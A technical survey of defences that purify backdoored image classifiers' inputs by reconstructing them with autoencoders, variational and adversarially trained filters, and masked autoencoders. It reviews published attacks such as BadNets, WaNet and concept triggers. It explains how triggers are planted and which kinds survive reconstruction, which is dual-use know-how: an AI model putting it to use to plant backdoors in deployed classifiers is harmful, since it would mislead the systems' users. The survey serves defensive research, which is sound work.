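# Removing image backdoor triggers by reconstructing the input with autoencoders, GANs and masked autoencoders

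## Backdoor triggers and the idea of reconstructing the input

A backdoor attack on an image classifier plants a hidden rule in it during training. The classifier labels ordinary images about as well as one that was not attacked, but when an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, it outputs a label that the attacker chose beforehand, the target label. The defences described here change the image and leave the classifier as it is. A second learned model, the reconstructor, rebuilds all or part of every image before it reaches the classifier. If this works, it removes the trigger and preserves the content. Researchers use the word purification for any change to an input that disables a trigger but leaves the content recognisable to the classifier.

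### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker has to do little to plant a backdoor. They copied randomly chosen training images from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies whatever label the attack called for. They then trained an ordinary network on the originals and the copies together. That corner is dark in every genuine MNIST image, so the pixel reliably distinguishes poisoned images from clean ones. Training minimises the sum of the errors on clean and poisoned images (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*), and a network can learn to give clean images their correct labels and poisoned images the attacker's labels.

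Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a different target digit. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the target label. A buyer who checks the classifier on held-out clean images would not notice the backdoor. The attack also worked on a detector of US traffic signs. After training on images of stop signs with a yellow square added, the network labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

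The attacker also needs little poisoned data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems with a success rate above 90%, using about 50 poisoned images in a training set of roughly 600,000.

Many triggers occupy only a small part of the image. For these local triggers, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, write the triggered image as

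Φ(x) = (1 − b) ⊙ x + b ⊙ θ

Here x is the clean image and θ the trigger pattern. The mask b holds a 1 at every pixel that the trigger occupies and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where b is 0 the original pixel stays, and where b is 1 the pattern replaces it. On a three-by-three image with brightness values from 0 to 255:

```
      x               b              θ              Φ(x)
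120   80   60      0  0  0       0    0    0     120   80   60
 90  200   70      0  0  1       0    0  255      90  200  255
 50   40   30      0  1  1       0  255    0      50  255    0
```

The trigger leaves six pixels unchanged and overwrites three values (70, 40 and 30). A defence cannot recover those values directly from Φ(x) and can only estimate them from the surrounding pixels, so this whole family of defences depends on models that estimate missing pixels well.

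The attacker must also choose which labels to give triggered images. In the common single-target version, every triggered image gets the same target label. Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all version, in which a triggered image of digit i gets the label i + 1.

### The triggers that recur in tests

The BadNets trigger is the basic case, a visible patch that is identical in every image. Tests of defences often include four other attacks, whose triggers are harder to remove by reconstruction, each for a different reason.

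Chen and colleagues' blended attack faintly overlays a second picture k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, on the whole image x, producing α·k + (1 − α)·x. With α = 0.2, a pixel with brightness 100 in x and 250 in k becomes 130. The attack changes almost every pixel but hides none completely.

Someone who looks through the training data may spot a poisoned image with the wrong label, such as a frog labelled "bird". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) avoid this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class. This alone hardly works, because the network can recognise a bird without the trigger; even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. They therefore distort the images slightly to make them harder to recognise, so that the network relies more on the trigger. They also repeat a small black-and-white pattern in all four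 corners, so that the flips and crops common in training cannot hide it.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a generator network to draw a new trigger for each image, and the classifier is trained to respond only when the trigger matches the image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, matching triggers activated the backdoor 99.32% of the time. When images carried a trigger made for another image, the classifier still gave 88.16% of them their true label. The triggers look like irregular coloured curves, often in several fragments.

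Nguyen and Tran's later attack, *WaNet* (2021), bends the image very slightly instead of adding a pattern, moving existing pixels along a fixed, smooth warping field. The training data also includes images with other random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. The attack succeeded on 99.55% of CIFAR-10 test images. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, compared with at most 7.7% for any of the four older kinds of trigger.

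Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, sort the five by extent and by whether the trigger varies between images:

| Attack | What it does to the image | Extent | Same for every image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | replaces a patch | local | yes |
| Blended | mixes in a second picture | image-wide | yes |
| Label-consistent | marks the corners | local | yes |
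| Input-aware | draws a shape fitted to the image | local | no |
| WaNet | shifts existing pixels | image-wide | no |

WaNet counts as varying even though its warping field is fixed, presumably because the same shift changes different pixel values in different pictures. Trigger names can also mislead. The "Blended" trigger in the tests by Sun and colleagues is an invisible patch of noise in the lower right corner, so a good result against it is little evidence of how well a defense handles an overlay that covers the whole image.

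### What the defender is trying to do

Given a suspect classifier f, the defender looks for a map ρ from images to images such that f(ρ(x)) = y for a clean image x with true label y, and f(ρ(Φ(x))) = y for its triggered version Φ(x). Preserving clean accuracy and removing triggers are each easy alone. A map that returns every image unchanged preserves clean accuracy but stops no attack, while one that turns every image plain grey removes all triggers but also the content f needs to classify the image.

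Reconstruction defences assume that an image's content is easier to predict than a trigger. A model trained on many ordinary photographs can fill in a missing piece of a dog from the rest of the dog. A coloured square in the corner has nothing to do with the dog, so a prediction from the surroundings is unlikely to include it. Sun and colleagues base their defence on this difference. The assumption seems safer for a patch than for a warp, where the content itself carries the trigger.

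Instead of purifying inputs, a defender can run a detector on each one and reject any that look suspicious. Detection is easier because it requires only a yes-or-no decision, while a reconstructor must produce an image that the classifier labels correctly. But rejecting an image leaves the user without a label, which is a problem for a car approaching a stop sign. The defender can also repair the model, for example by pruning neurons or retraining it. A successful repair removes the backdoor permanently, but it requires access to the weights, which customers who use the classifier through a cloud service do not have.

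Purification avoids both problems but adds computation to every prediction. Unless a detector first picks out the suspicious images, the reconstructor has to process the clean ones as well. Guo and colleagues warn that a defender who cleans every input must avoid degrading the images so much that accuracy suffers.

### What the defender knows

A white-box defender can inspect the classifier's weights and internal activations, while a black-box defender sees only its inputs and outputs. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) adds an intermediate grey-box setting, where the defender has part of the weights, some validation data or a surrogate model.

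The term "black-box" does not specify whether the defender has clean images or how much output the model returns. Guo and colleagues allow a black-box defender a set of clean images, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy rule this out. Sun and colleagues use only the predicted label, not the class probabilities, so this kind of defence cannot detect a drop in the classifier's confidence.

A blind defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor or whether a given image carries a trigger. Someone with full access to the weights can still be blind in this sense. The defence must therefore also work on clean images and clean models, which are presumably the usual case in most deployments. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has no access to the model and does not know which images are poisoned, but does have a trustworthy image-tagging model trained elsewhere.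 "No clean data" in such papers therefore means no clean data for the task at hand, since the models that rebuild the input were themselves trained on many images.

### Measuring success

Three percentages describe how well a defence works. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of images without a trigger that the classifier labels correctly, measured with the defence running unless stated otherwise. Backdoored accuracy (BA) is the share of triggered images that get their true label. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that get the target label.

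Turner and colleagues measure ASR only over images that do not belong to the target class. Without this restriction, a classifier that made no mistakes would have an ASR of 10% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

A low ASR is not enough, although papers often put ASR first. If a defence processes 1,000 triggered images and ends with an ASR of 2% and a BA of 70%, 20 images get the target label, 700 get the true label, and 280 get some other wrong label. The attacker has almost completely failed to impose the target label, but the system still misclassifies 30% of the images.

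This happened when Sun and colleagues tried a strong blur against the label-consistent trigger on CIFAR-10. ASR fell to 2.5%, but BA reached only 56.1%, so about 41% of the triggered images received a label that was neither correct nor the attacker's target. The blur had damaged the content as well as the trigger. In their CIFAR-10 tests with patch triggers, the same blur cut CA from 93.3% to 63.6%. The plain grey image described above is the extreme case. The classifier gives every grey image the same label, so ASR is zero unless that label is the target.

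The drop in CA when the defence is added shows how much accuracy ordinary users lose. The gap between CA and BA with the defence in place shows how much the trigger still lowers accuracy.

### Rebuilding everything, or only the suspicious part

A reconstructor can redraw the whole image. The first defence of this type, in 2017, passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again. SemPurify is a current and far more complex version. It extracts tags and visual features from the image, blurs the image to break up any trigger, and then uses a text-to-image model, guided by the tags and features, to restore the blurred image.

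Whole-image reconstruction does not require the trigger's location, so it is the natural candidate for removing overlays and warps. But it also redraws the clean parts of the image. Yu and colleagues object that earlier restoration methods of this kind alter fine detail, and they add the tags and features to limit the loss. Losing detail matters less for recognizing a dog than for recognizing a person, because a slightly altered face may look like someone else's.

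The alternative is to find a suspicious region and rebuild only that. BDMAE, by Sun and colleagues, does this with a masked autoencoder, a model that predicts hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. TRIM, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, instead uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions, and sets the large ones aside as probable main objects or background. It inpaints each remaining region in turn, replacing it with content predicted from the rest of the image, and runs the classifier each time. If the label changes, TRIM treats that region as suspicious. It then inpaints all the suspicious regions of the original image in one pass.

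Removal then depends on locating the trigger. Removing part of the real object can also change the label, so TRIM skips large regions, which may cause it to miss a large trigger. If an image carries two triggers and one dominates, removing the weaker one doesn't change the label, so the search misses it. Sun and colleagues point out that removing only part of a complex trigger may not help either, because the classifier can still respond to what remains. They restrict their own method to local triggers, and Yu and colleagues argue that masking methods struggle when the pattern spreads through the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list blended triggers among those that TRIM handles, but it is unclear how a region-by-region search would locate an overlay that covers every region.

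## Autoencoders that compress the image

The simplest reconstructor is an autoencoder with a bottleneck. The encoder compresses an image of d pixel values into a code of k numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into d pixel values. Because k is smaller than d, the network cannot copy every possible image. Training makes the code capture patterns that many training images share, such as the strokes of handwritten digits, and the output lacks whatever the code leaves out.

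Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, proposed placing an autoencoder in front of a suspect classifier. They considered a company that buys a trained classifier from a vendor it cannot fully trust. The vendor may have locked the weights, and the company may have no labels for its images, since it bought the classifier to label them. An autoencoder requires neither weights nor labels, but it does require legitimate images, meaning images of the kind the classifier is supposed to handle.

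### The loss and the argument built on it

Training compares each output with the image that went in. For n training images x₁ to xₙ, it minimises the mean squared error

E(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ ‖r(w, xᵢ) − xᵢ‖²

Here w stands for the autoencoder's weights, r(w, x) is its output for the image x, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. A pixel that is off by 10 adds 100 to the sum and one off by 20 adds 400, so a few large errors can add more to the sum than many small ones.

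Liu and colleagues argue from this loss that the output for a legitimate image is close to the input, so the classifier should label it as before. They expect an image from another source to come out badly distorted, because it has features that the autoencoder never learned to encode, so it should no longer set off the backdoor. A later survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), similarly explains that the reconstruction is imperfect, particularly where the trigger is, so the classifier is unlikely to recognise the trigger.

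The second half of the argument, that the autoencoder distorts triggers, is weaker than the first. The loss has no term for triggers, and training does not penalise the network for reproducing something unfamiliar, so the distortion is only a side effect of the narrow code. If the code were as large as the input (k = d), the network could learn to copy any input, including its trigger. The defence therefore depends on how much the bottleneck discards and whether that includes the trigger.

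### The MNIST experiment

The classifier in the 2017 test had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 MNIST image, then 300 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The trigger was the digit 4 printed in a computer font. Liu and colleagues trained ten models with a backdoor, or "Trojan", on the 60,000 MNIST training images plus 864 printed 4s. The first model learned to label printed 4s as "0", the second as "1", and so on up to "9". Liu and colleagues also trained one model without a backdoor.

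The autoencoder had three hidden layers and was trained only on the 60,000 MNIST images. Its middle layer used the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the other layers used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The test used 10,000 handwritten digits and 1,016 printed 4s. The number of printed 4s equals the 864 used in training plus the 152 used to measure the attack, so the classifiers had presumably been trained on most of these triggers, while the autoencoder had not been trained on any.

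| | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Printed 4s given the target label, average of ten trojaned models | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Clean accuracy, model without a backdoor | 97.97% | 96.97% |
| Clean accuracy, average of ten trojaned models | 97.77% | 95.41% |

The defence thus disabled 90.2% of the triggers, and this figure probably understates the result. Each of the ten models has a different target label. If the backdoors had stopped working altogether and all ten models gave a reconstructed image the same label, that label would still match one model's target, for an average activation rate of 10%. The measured rate was 9.8%. Even a correct answer of "4" counts as an activation for the model whose target is "4". Liu and colleagues also compared the labels directly and found that, on printed 4s, the trojaned models gave the same output as the clean model in 96.8% of cases.

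The paper gives no figure for how many reconstructed 4s were labeled "4". Some reconstructions were too distorted for a person to tell which digit they showed. Accuracy on backdoored images may therefore have been poor even though the attack failed.

Reconstruction lowered clean accuracy by 1.00 percentage point for the clean model and by an average of 2.36 points for the trojaned ones. The paper does not explain the difference. Perhaps reconstruction smooths some handwritten digits until they resemble printed ones, which the trojaned models had learned to mislabel. The gap could also be partly chance, since there was only one clean model for comparison.

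The same paper tested two alternatives on the same backdoors. Decision trees used to detect anomalous inputs flagged 99.8% of the printed 4s, but also 12.2% of the legitimate digits. Retraining the classifier on 12,000 labelled images cut activation to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Activation can fall below 10% because retrained models can make different predictions from one another. Of the three defenses, only the autoencoder required neither labels nor access to the weights.

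### Why printed digits are an easy case

A printed 4 fills the whole image and no part of it comes from MNIST, so the autoencoder can distort all of it without harming the defence. With a patch trigger, most of the image is legitimate, so the autoencoder must preserve nearly every pixel while changing the few that form the trigger. A network that blurred every unfamiliar image beyond recognition would have done well in the 2017 test, but it would be useless for recovering the label of a stop sign with a sticker on it.

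Liu and colleagues argue that a good trigger must come from outside the legitimate distribution, since otherwise ordinary testing would expose it. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues placed in the corner of MNIST digits meets that condition. But a 7 with a bright corner differs from an ordinary 7 in only one of 784 pixel values, and being outside the distribution does not determine how strongly the autoencoder will react. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is good evidence that compression breaks triggers that are entire foreign images, but it does not show that compression removes a patch.

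### What a linear autoencoder does to a trigger

An autoencoder without sigmoids or ReLUs is simple enough to work out exactly. The mean squared error is lowest when the network projects each image onto the k directions in which the training images vary most, their main principal components. If m is the average training image and P the projection, the output is

r(x) = m + P(x − m)

Now add a trigger t to the image. Because P is linear,

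r(x + t) = r(x) + Pt

The output is the reconstruction of the clean image plus any part of the trigger that remains after the projection. This also holds for patches that replace pixels, which change the image by t = b ⊙ (θ − x), where b is the mask and θ is the pattern from the earlier formula.

The energy of a trigger t is the sum of its squared pixel values. If t points in a random direction, its energy is, on average, spread equally over d perpendicular directions. P keeps k of these, so on average k/d of the energy survives. For an MNIST image, where d = 784, that is about 4% at k = 32 and 38% at k = 300. The trigger's strength is the square root of its energy, so about 20% of the original strength remains at k = 32 and 62% at k = 300.

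Few real triggers point in a random direction, and a case with four pixels shows how much this matters. Suppose that the training images are nearly uniform in brightness and k = 1. The best projection then replaces every pixel with the average of the four. A clean image (100, 120, 110, 90) becomes 105 everywhere. These three triggers all have the same energy, 6,400:

| Trigger t | What survives, Pt | Share of energy kept |
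|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 80), one bright pixel | (20, 20, 20, 20) | 25% |
| (40, −40, 40, −40), a fine alternating pattern | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0% |
| (40, 40, 40, 40), an even brightening | (40, 40, 40, 40) | 100% |

The bright pixel keeps exactly k/d of its energy, spread over the whole image. The autoencoder removes the alternating pattern but fully preserves the even brightening, because the brightening lies along the one direction it keeps. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the main components of photographs are mostly smooth. A large soft overlay therefore survives much better than a small sharp patch with the same energy.

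The single-pixel trigger on MNIST is unusually easy to remove. It sits in a corner that is dark in every genuine image, so none of the principal components that describe the digits includes that pixel, and the projection removes the trigger entirely. In a set of colour photographs, the corners vary about as much as the rest of the image, so success on MNIST is a poor guide to success on photographs.

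The value of k also determines the damage to clean images, whose average squared error equals the variance of the training images along the d − k discarded directions. Raising k from 32 to 300 reduces that error but lets through more than nine times as much of a random trigger's energy. This compromise is workable only because images vary mostly along a few directions, so a small k can preserve most of the content. No choice of k helps against a trigger that lies in the same directions as the content.

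Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, so a trigger's effect on their output depends on the image that carries it. The formula for Pt is therefore only approximate, but the trade-off in choosing k remains.

### Tests with patches

The 2017 defence became a common baseline. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit of attacks and defences, includes it as a black-box method that requires only images to train the autoencoder.

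A trigger that is only partly removed may fail to activate the backdoor. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) measured how closely a trigger must match the one used in training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-grey square in the corner as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time reduced attack success from 100% to below 50%. Dimming its grey pixels also sharply reduced attack success, but brightening them made no difference. An autoencoder may therefore be able to stop such an attack by weakening or blurring the patch, without removing it completely.

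They then tested a convolutional autoencoder, which processes the image with small sliding filters, on two common classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The "blended" trigger in this test was the same small corner square at 20% opacity rather than an overlay on the whole image, and the label-consistent trigger was a symmetrical pattern at 25% opacity.

| Classifier | Trigger | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
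|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | opaque square | 91.9% → 86.4% | 100% → 2.1% |
| VGG-19 | faint square | 91.5% → 86.0% | 100% → 1.7% |
| VGG-19 | label-consistent | 91.3% → 85.4% | 95.6% → 2.3% |
| ResNet-34 | opaque square | 94.1% → 87.5% | 100% → 2.7% |
| ResNet-34 | faint square | 93.1% → 87.2% | 100% → 1.9% |
| ResNet-34 | label-consistent | 93.1% → 88.4% | 98.7% → 2.1% |

These results are direct evidence that a plain autoencoder can stop a patch. The remaining attack success is close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. A classifier that is right 86.4% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong labels gives each of them to about 1.5% of images. The autoencoder lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 to 6.6 points, much more than on MNIST. The results do not include backdoored accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered images the classifier labeled correctly.

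Much of this success may come from the fragility of the triggers. Li and colleagues also tried shrinking the image by four pixels and padding it with black at random, which requires no training or clean images. Attack success fell to between 1.5% and 1.8% for the two squares and to 3.7% and 4.8% for the label-consistent trigger. Clean accuracy was higher than with the autoencoder in all six comparisons; for ResNet-34 with the opaque square, it was 91.4% instead of 87.5%. The autoencoder therefore had little advantage over resizing on these triggers.

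An attacker can also make triggers less fragile. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the opaque square again succeeded 100% of the time against the shrinking defence. An attacker who expected an autoencoder could presumably prepare for it similarly. In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020), image triggers generated using an autoencoder kept a 95.4% success rate against input preprocessing, compared with 0% for triggers generated without one.

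The defence does much worse against a more flexible patch attack. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), a generator network draws many different square triggers for each target label and places each one at one of several positions. A plain autoencoder trained on clean data stopped this attack on MNIST and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell by 4.8% on clean images and by 25% on triggered ones. Elsewhere the paper uses accuracy on triggered images to mean the attack's success rate, which was close to 100% before the defence, so the classifier apparently still gave about three quarters of the triggered images the target label.

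The paper attributes this result to the amount of detail in CIFAR-10 images, which makes them hard to reconstruct. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues used the same dataset. Their classifier had learned to respond to one exact pattern in one place, while the dynamic attack trained its classifier on many patterns and positions, which presumably made it more tolerant of distortion. Consistent with this, flipping the image cut the success rate of Li and colleagues' corner squares to about 1%, but that of the dynamic attack only to 88.6%.

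The dynamic attack also withstood a cruder form of compression, which shrinks a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16, leaving a quarter as many values, and then enlarges it again. Two versions of the attack still succeeded 57.4% and 66.5% of the time. A narrower bottleneck would probably have weakened the triggers further, but accuracy on clean images had already dropped by more than 15%.

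### Triggers that resemble ordinary content

The autoencoder defense has fewer independent tests than the literature suggests. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) republished the 2020 table of results. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports on classifiers built from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Its CIFAR-10 results for the autoencoder against BadNets and blended triggers match the 2020 VGG-19 figures to the decimal, in both clean accuracy and attack success. Such different classifiers are very unlikely to produce identical figures by chance, so these two results should not count as confirmation.

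The same caution applies to the rest of that table. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the autoencoder reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 96.2% to 2.7%. It reduced the success rate of Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, only from 93.4% to 78.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about 5.5 points in both cases, so the reconstruction was probably about equally strong. The linear example predicts that a soft reflection will survive. The CIFAR-10 figure for reflections, 95.4%, is less informative because the autoencoder seems to have barely altered the images. Clean accuracy fell there by only 0.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the patch.

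WaNet's warp also affects the whole image, but its attack success rate fell from 91.6% to 2.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. A slight warp changes pixel values mainly along edges, which compression tends to blur. Whether a trigger survives the bottleneck apparently depends more on how smooth the change is than on how much of the image it covers.

Some attacks add nothing to the image. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* uses a concept already in the picture, such as water, as the trigger. The attacker picks training images that show the concept strongly and gives them the target label. An autoencoder that preserves the water in a photograph also preserves the trigger, and with the autoencoder in place the attack still succeeded on 98.8% of CIFAR-10 test images and 80.6% of those from Tiny-ImageNet. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) uses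 attributes of an image as the trigger. Its attack success stayed above 45% on both faces and ImageNet photographs after an autoencoder trained on ImageNet had rebuilt them. These attacks break Liu and colleagues' starting assumption that a trigger comes from outside the legitimate distribution.

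## Variational and adversarially trained filters

Nguyen and Tran presented their input-aware attack as evidence that backdoor research relied too heavily on fixed, universal triggers. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) introduces two filters that reconstruct the input, designed for attacks that use many triggers or several target labels.

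Do and colleagues first tried to recover the input-aware triggers from the classifier. They optimised a separate pattern for each image, trained a generator to produce a pattern for each image, and trained another to regenerate the whole image. They also tried Neural Cleanse, an existing method that searches for one trigger per class. None of these reproduced the real triggers, so they looked for a filter F that works without knowledge of the trigger. The classifier should give F's output the true label, and the output should look like the clean image, whether or not the input carries a trigger.

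Both filters learn from clean, correctly labeled images, and both losses include the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Training F on that probability requires gradients through the classifier, which in practice means access to its weights. The 2017 autoencoder needed neither labels nor the classifier's weights.

### Variational Input Filtering

Variational Input Filtering (VIF) uses a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the image's code, whereas an ordinary encoder outputs only the number itself. The decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. Because the noise is a separate input, training can adjust μ and σ by gradient descent, as *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*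 (2019) explains.

For a clean image x with label y, the VIF loss is

L = −log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁‖F(x) − x‖ + λ₂ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the classification term. It is about 0.1 when the classifier gives the true label a probability, p(y | F(x)), of 90% after filtering, and 2.3 when that probability is 10%. The second term is the reconstruction error. The third is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the code's distribution for this image, q(z|x), is from a standard normal distribution, p(z). Do and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.003.

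For each number in the code, the KL divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives only noise, with no information about the image. A precise value such as μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8. Multiplied by 0.003, this adds about 0.011 to the loss, so the precision lowers the total loss only if it reduces the other two terms by more than that.

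Averaged over all images, the KL term equals the mutual information between the image x and the code z plus a quantity that is never negative. Mutual information measures how much information the code carries about the image, so a low average KL term guarantees that the code carries little. The decoder receives only the code, so its output cannot contain more information about the image than the code does.

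This limit applies to content and triggers alike. Content has an advantage because the other two terms reward the filter for preserving it, while the clean training images contain no triggers. A simplified case shows the effect. Take a linear variational autoencoder trained on squared error alone, and consider one direction in which images can change. If clean images vary along it with variance s², a code that leaves an average squared error of D costs at least ½ ln(s²/D). Training then minimises

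λ₁D + (λ₂/2) ln(s²/D)

The minimum is at D = λ₂/(2λ₁). A trigger that shifts the image by t along this direction shifts the output by (1 − D/s²)t on average, or by nothing if s² is smaller than D. For a shift of 40 brightness units:

| Variance of clean images in the trigger's direction | Shift in output, D = 100 | Shift in output, D = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
| 400 | 30 | 20 |
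| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling λ₂ doubles D, which weakens the trigger most in directions where clean images vary moderately and hardly affects it where they vary a lot. A plain linear bottleneck, by contrast, keeps or discards each direction completely. These figures are only a guide, because the real filter is nonlinear and its loss uses the unsquared error, but they suggest that VIF will have the most trouble with triggers that resemble ordinary image content.

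Do and colleagues tested values of λ₂ from 0 to 1 against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. With small values, clean accuracy and attack success both stayed high, because the code preserved the trigger along with the content. They chose 0.003 because it gave the best backdoored accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the other datasets. A real defender could not tune λ₂ this way, since measuring backdoored accuracy requires triggered images, but the same value did work on all the datasets.

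The KL term limits only what passes through the code. Do and colleagues also tested a network with skip connections, which carry detail directly from encoder to decoder. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.3 points, but attack success stayed above 98% for all five attacks. The KL term fell almost to zero because the network could reconstruct images without the code, and changing λ₂ had no effect on attack success. The simplest of the four networks they tried had the opposite problem and lost 33 to 41 points of clean accuracy. They had adopted the variational design partly to make the filter depend less on its architecture, but the results still depended on which network they used.

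### Adversarial Input Filtering

VIF learns nothing about how the suspect classifier reacts to triggers. Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF) adds a second network, a generator G, which produces artificial triggers for that classifier. The filter in AIF is a plain autoencoder with no KL term. Do and colleagues first train each network separately for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and then update them in turn. One round works as follows:

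1. Take a clean image x with true label y, such as a frog, and choose a class k at random, such as "ship".
2. Give G the class k and 128 random numbers. It outputs a mask m and a pattern p.
3. Blend the pattern into the image to get x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p. The mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the pattern may be opaque or faint.
4. Update G so that the classifier labels x̃ as a ship, both before and after filtering.
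5. Update F so that the classifier labels both F(x) and F(x̃) as a frog, and so that both look like the clean x.

The generator's loss is

L_G = −log p(k | x̃) + λ₀ max(‖m‖ − δ, 0) − λ₃ log p(k | F(x̃))

The first term keeps the loss high unless the pattern changes the classifier's output to k, which prevents useless triggers. The second term penalises masks whose size ‖m‖ exceeds a limit δ. Without a limit, G could set the mask to 1 everywhere and replace the whole frog, leaving F nothing to rebuild it from. The third term favours triggers that the current filter fails to remove, so F continues to train on examples it can learn from.

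The size penalty alone was too weak to stop G from producing larger and larger triggers as F improved. Do and colleagues therefore also rescale any mask m whose size exceeds the limit δ, replacing it with δm/‖m‖. With δ = 0.05, this divides every value in a mask of size 0.2 by four.

The filter's loss applies the same two requirements to the clean image and its triggered copy:

L_F = −log p(y | F(x)) + λ₁‖F(x) − x‖ − λ₄ log p(y | F(x̃)) + λ₅‖F(x̃) − x‖

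The last term compares F(x̃) with the clean x, so F has to remove the trigger instead of copying it. A defender can make this comparison only because G added the trigger to a known clean image.

The gain from rescaling is modest. In tests by Do and colleagues on CIFAR-10, rescaling improved clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points but raised attack success for four of the five attacks. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, it raised attack success with blended pictures from 0.9% to 7.5%.

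### Results on four datasets

The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that Do and colleagues sorted into eight classes by whether the person wore make-up, was smiling and had an open mouth. The researchers trained the filters on 70% of each test set and evaluated them on the remaining 30%.

Three of the five attacks extend older attacks to use several triggers. BadNet+ uses 20 random patches at different positions, each 5 by 5 pixels (8 by 8 on CelebA). Noise blending overlays one of several full-size noise images at 10% opacity, and image blending does the same with five colourful pictures. The other two are the input-aware attack and WaNet. All five had success rates of nearly 100% before filtering.

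Each cell below gives the attack success rate with the filter running, then the recovery loss, which is clean accuracy without the filter minus backdoored accuracy with it, in percentage points.

| Attack | Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ | VIF | 2.4 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 11.3 | 0.0 / 3.6 | 9.3 / 4.9 |
| BadNet+ | AIF | 3.8 / 4.9 | 2.4 / 9.0 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 6.5 |
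| Noise blending | VIF | 0.0 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 7.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 11.5 / 4.1 |
| Noise blending | AIF | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 6.5 |
| Image blending | VIF | 0.1 / 0.4 | 10.5 / 16.5 | 12.1 / 16.6 | 14.3 / 5.6 |
| Image blending | AIF | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 7.1 | 7.5 / 9.5 | 18.4 / 9.2 |
| Input-aware | VIF | 1.3 / 1.8 | 3.1 / 12.4 | 0.0 / 1.9 | 11.6 / 6.3 |
| Input-aware | AIF | 1.1 / 1.7 | 5.3 / 11.9 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 10.4 / 7.7 |
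| WaNet | VIF | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4.0 / 10.7 | 3.7 / 3.9 | 8.3 / 4.2 |
| WaNet | AIF | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 5.7 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 12.8 / 5.7 |

Neither filter lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.6 points on MNIST or GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, VIF lowered it by 6.4 to 8.0 points and AIF by 4.3 to 5.6. On CelebA, the loss was smaller for VIF (3.2 to 4.6 points) than for AIF (3.7 to 6.5). Do and colleagues attribute AIF's advantage on CIFAR-10 to its selectivity, since it learns to discard only what might be malicious, but this does not explain the CelebA results.

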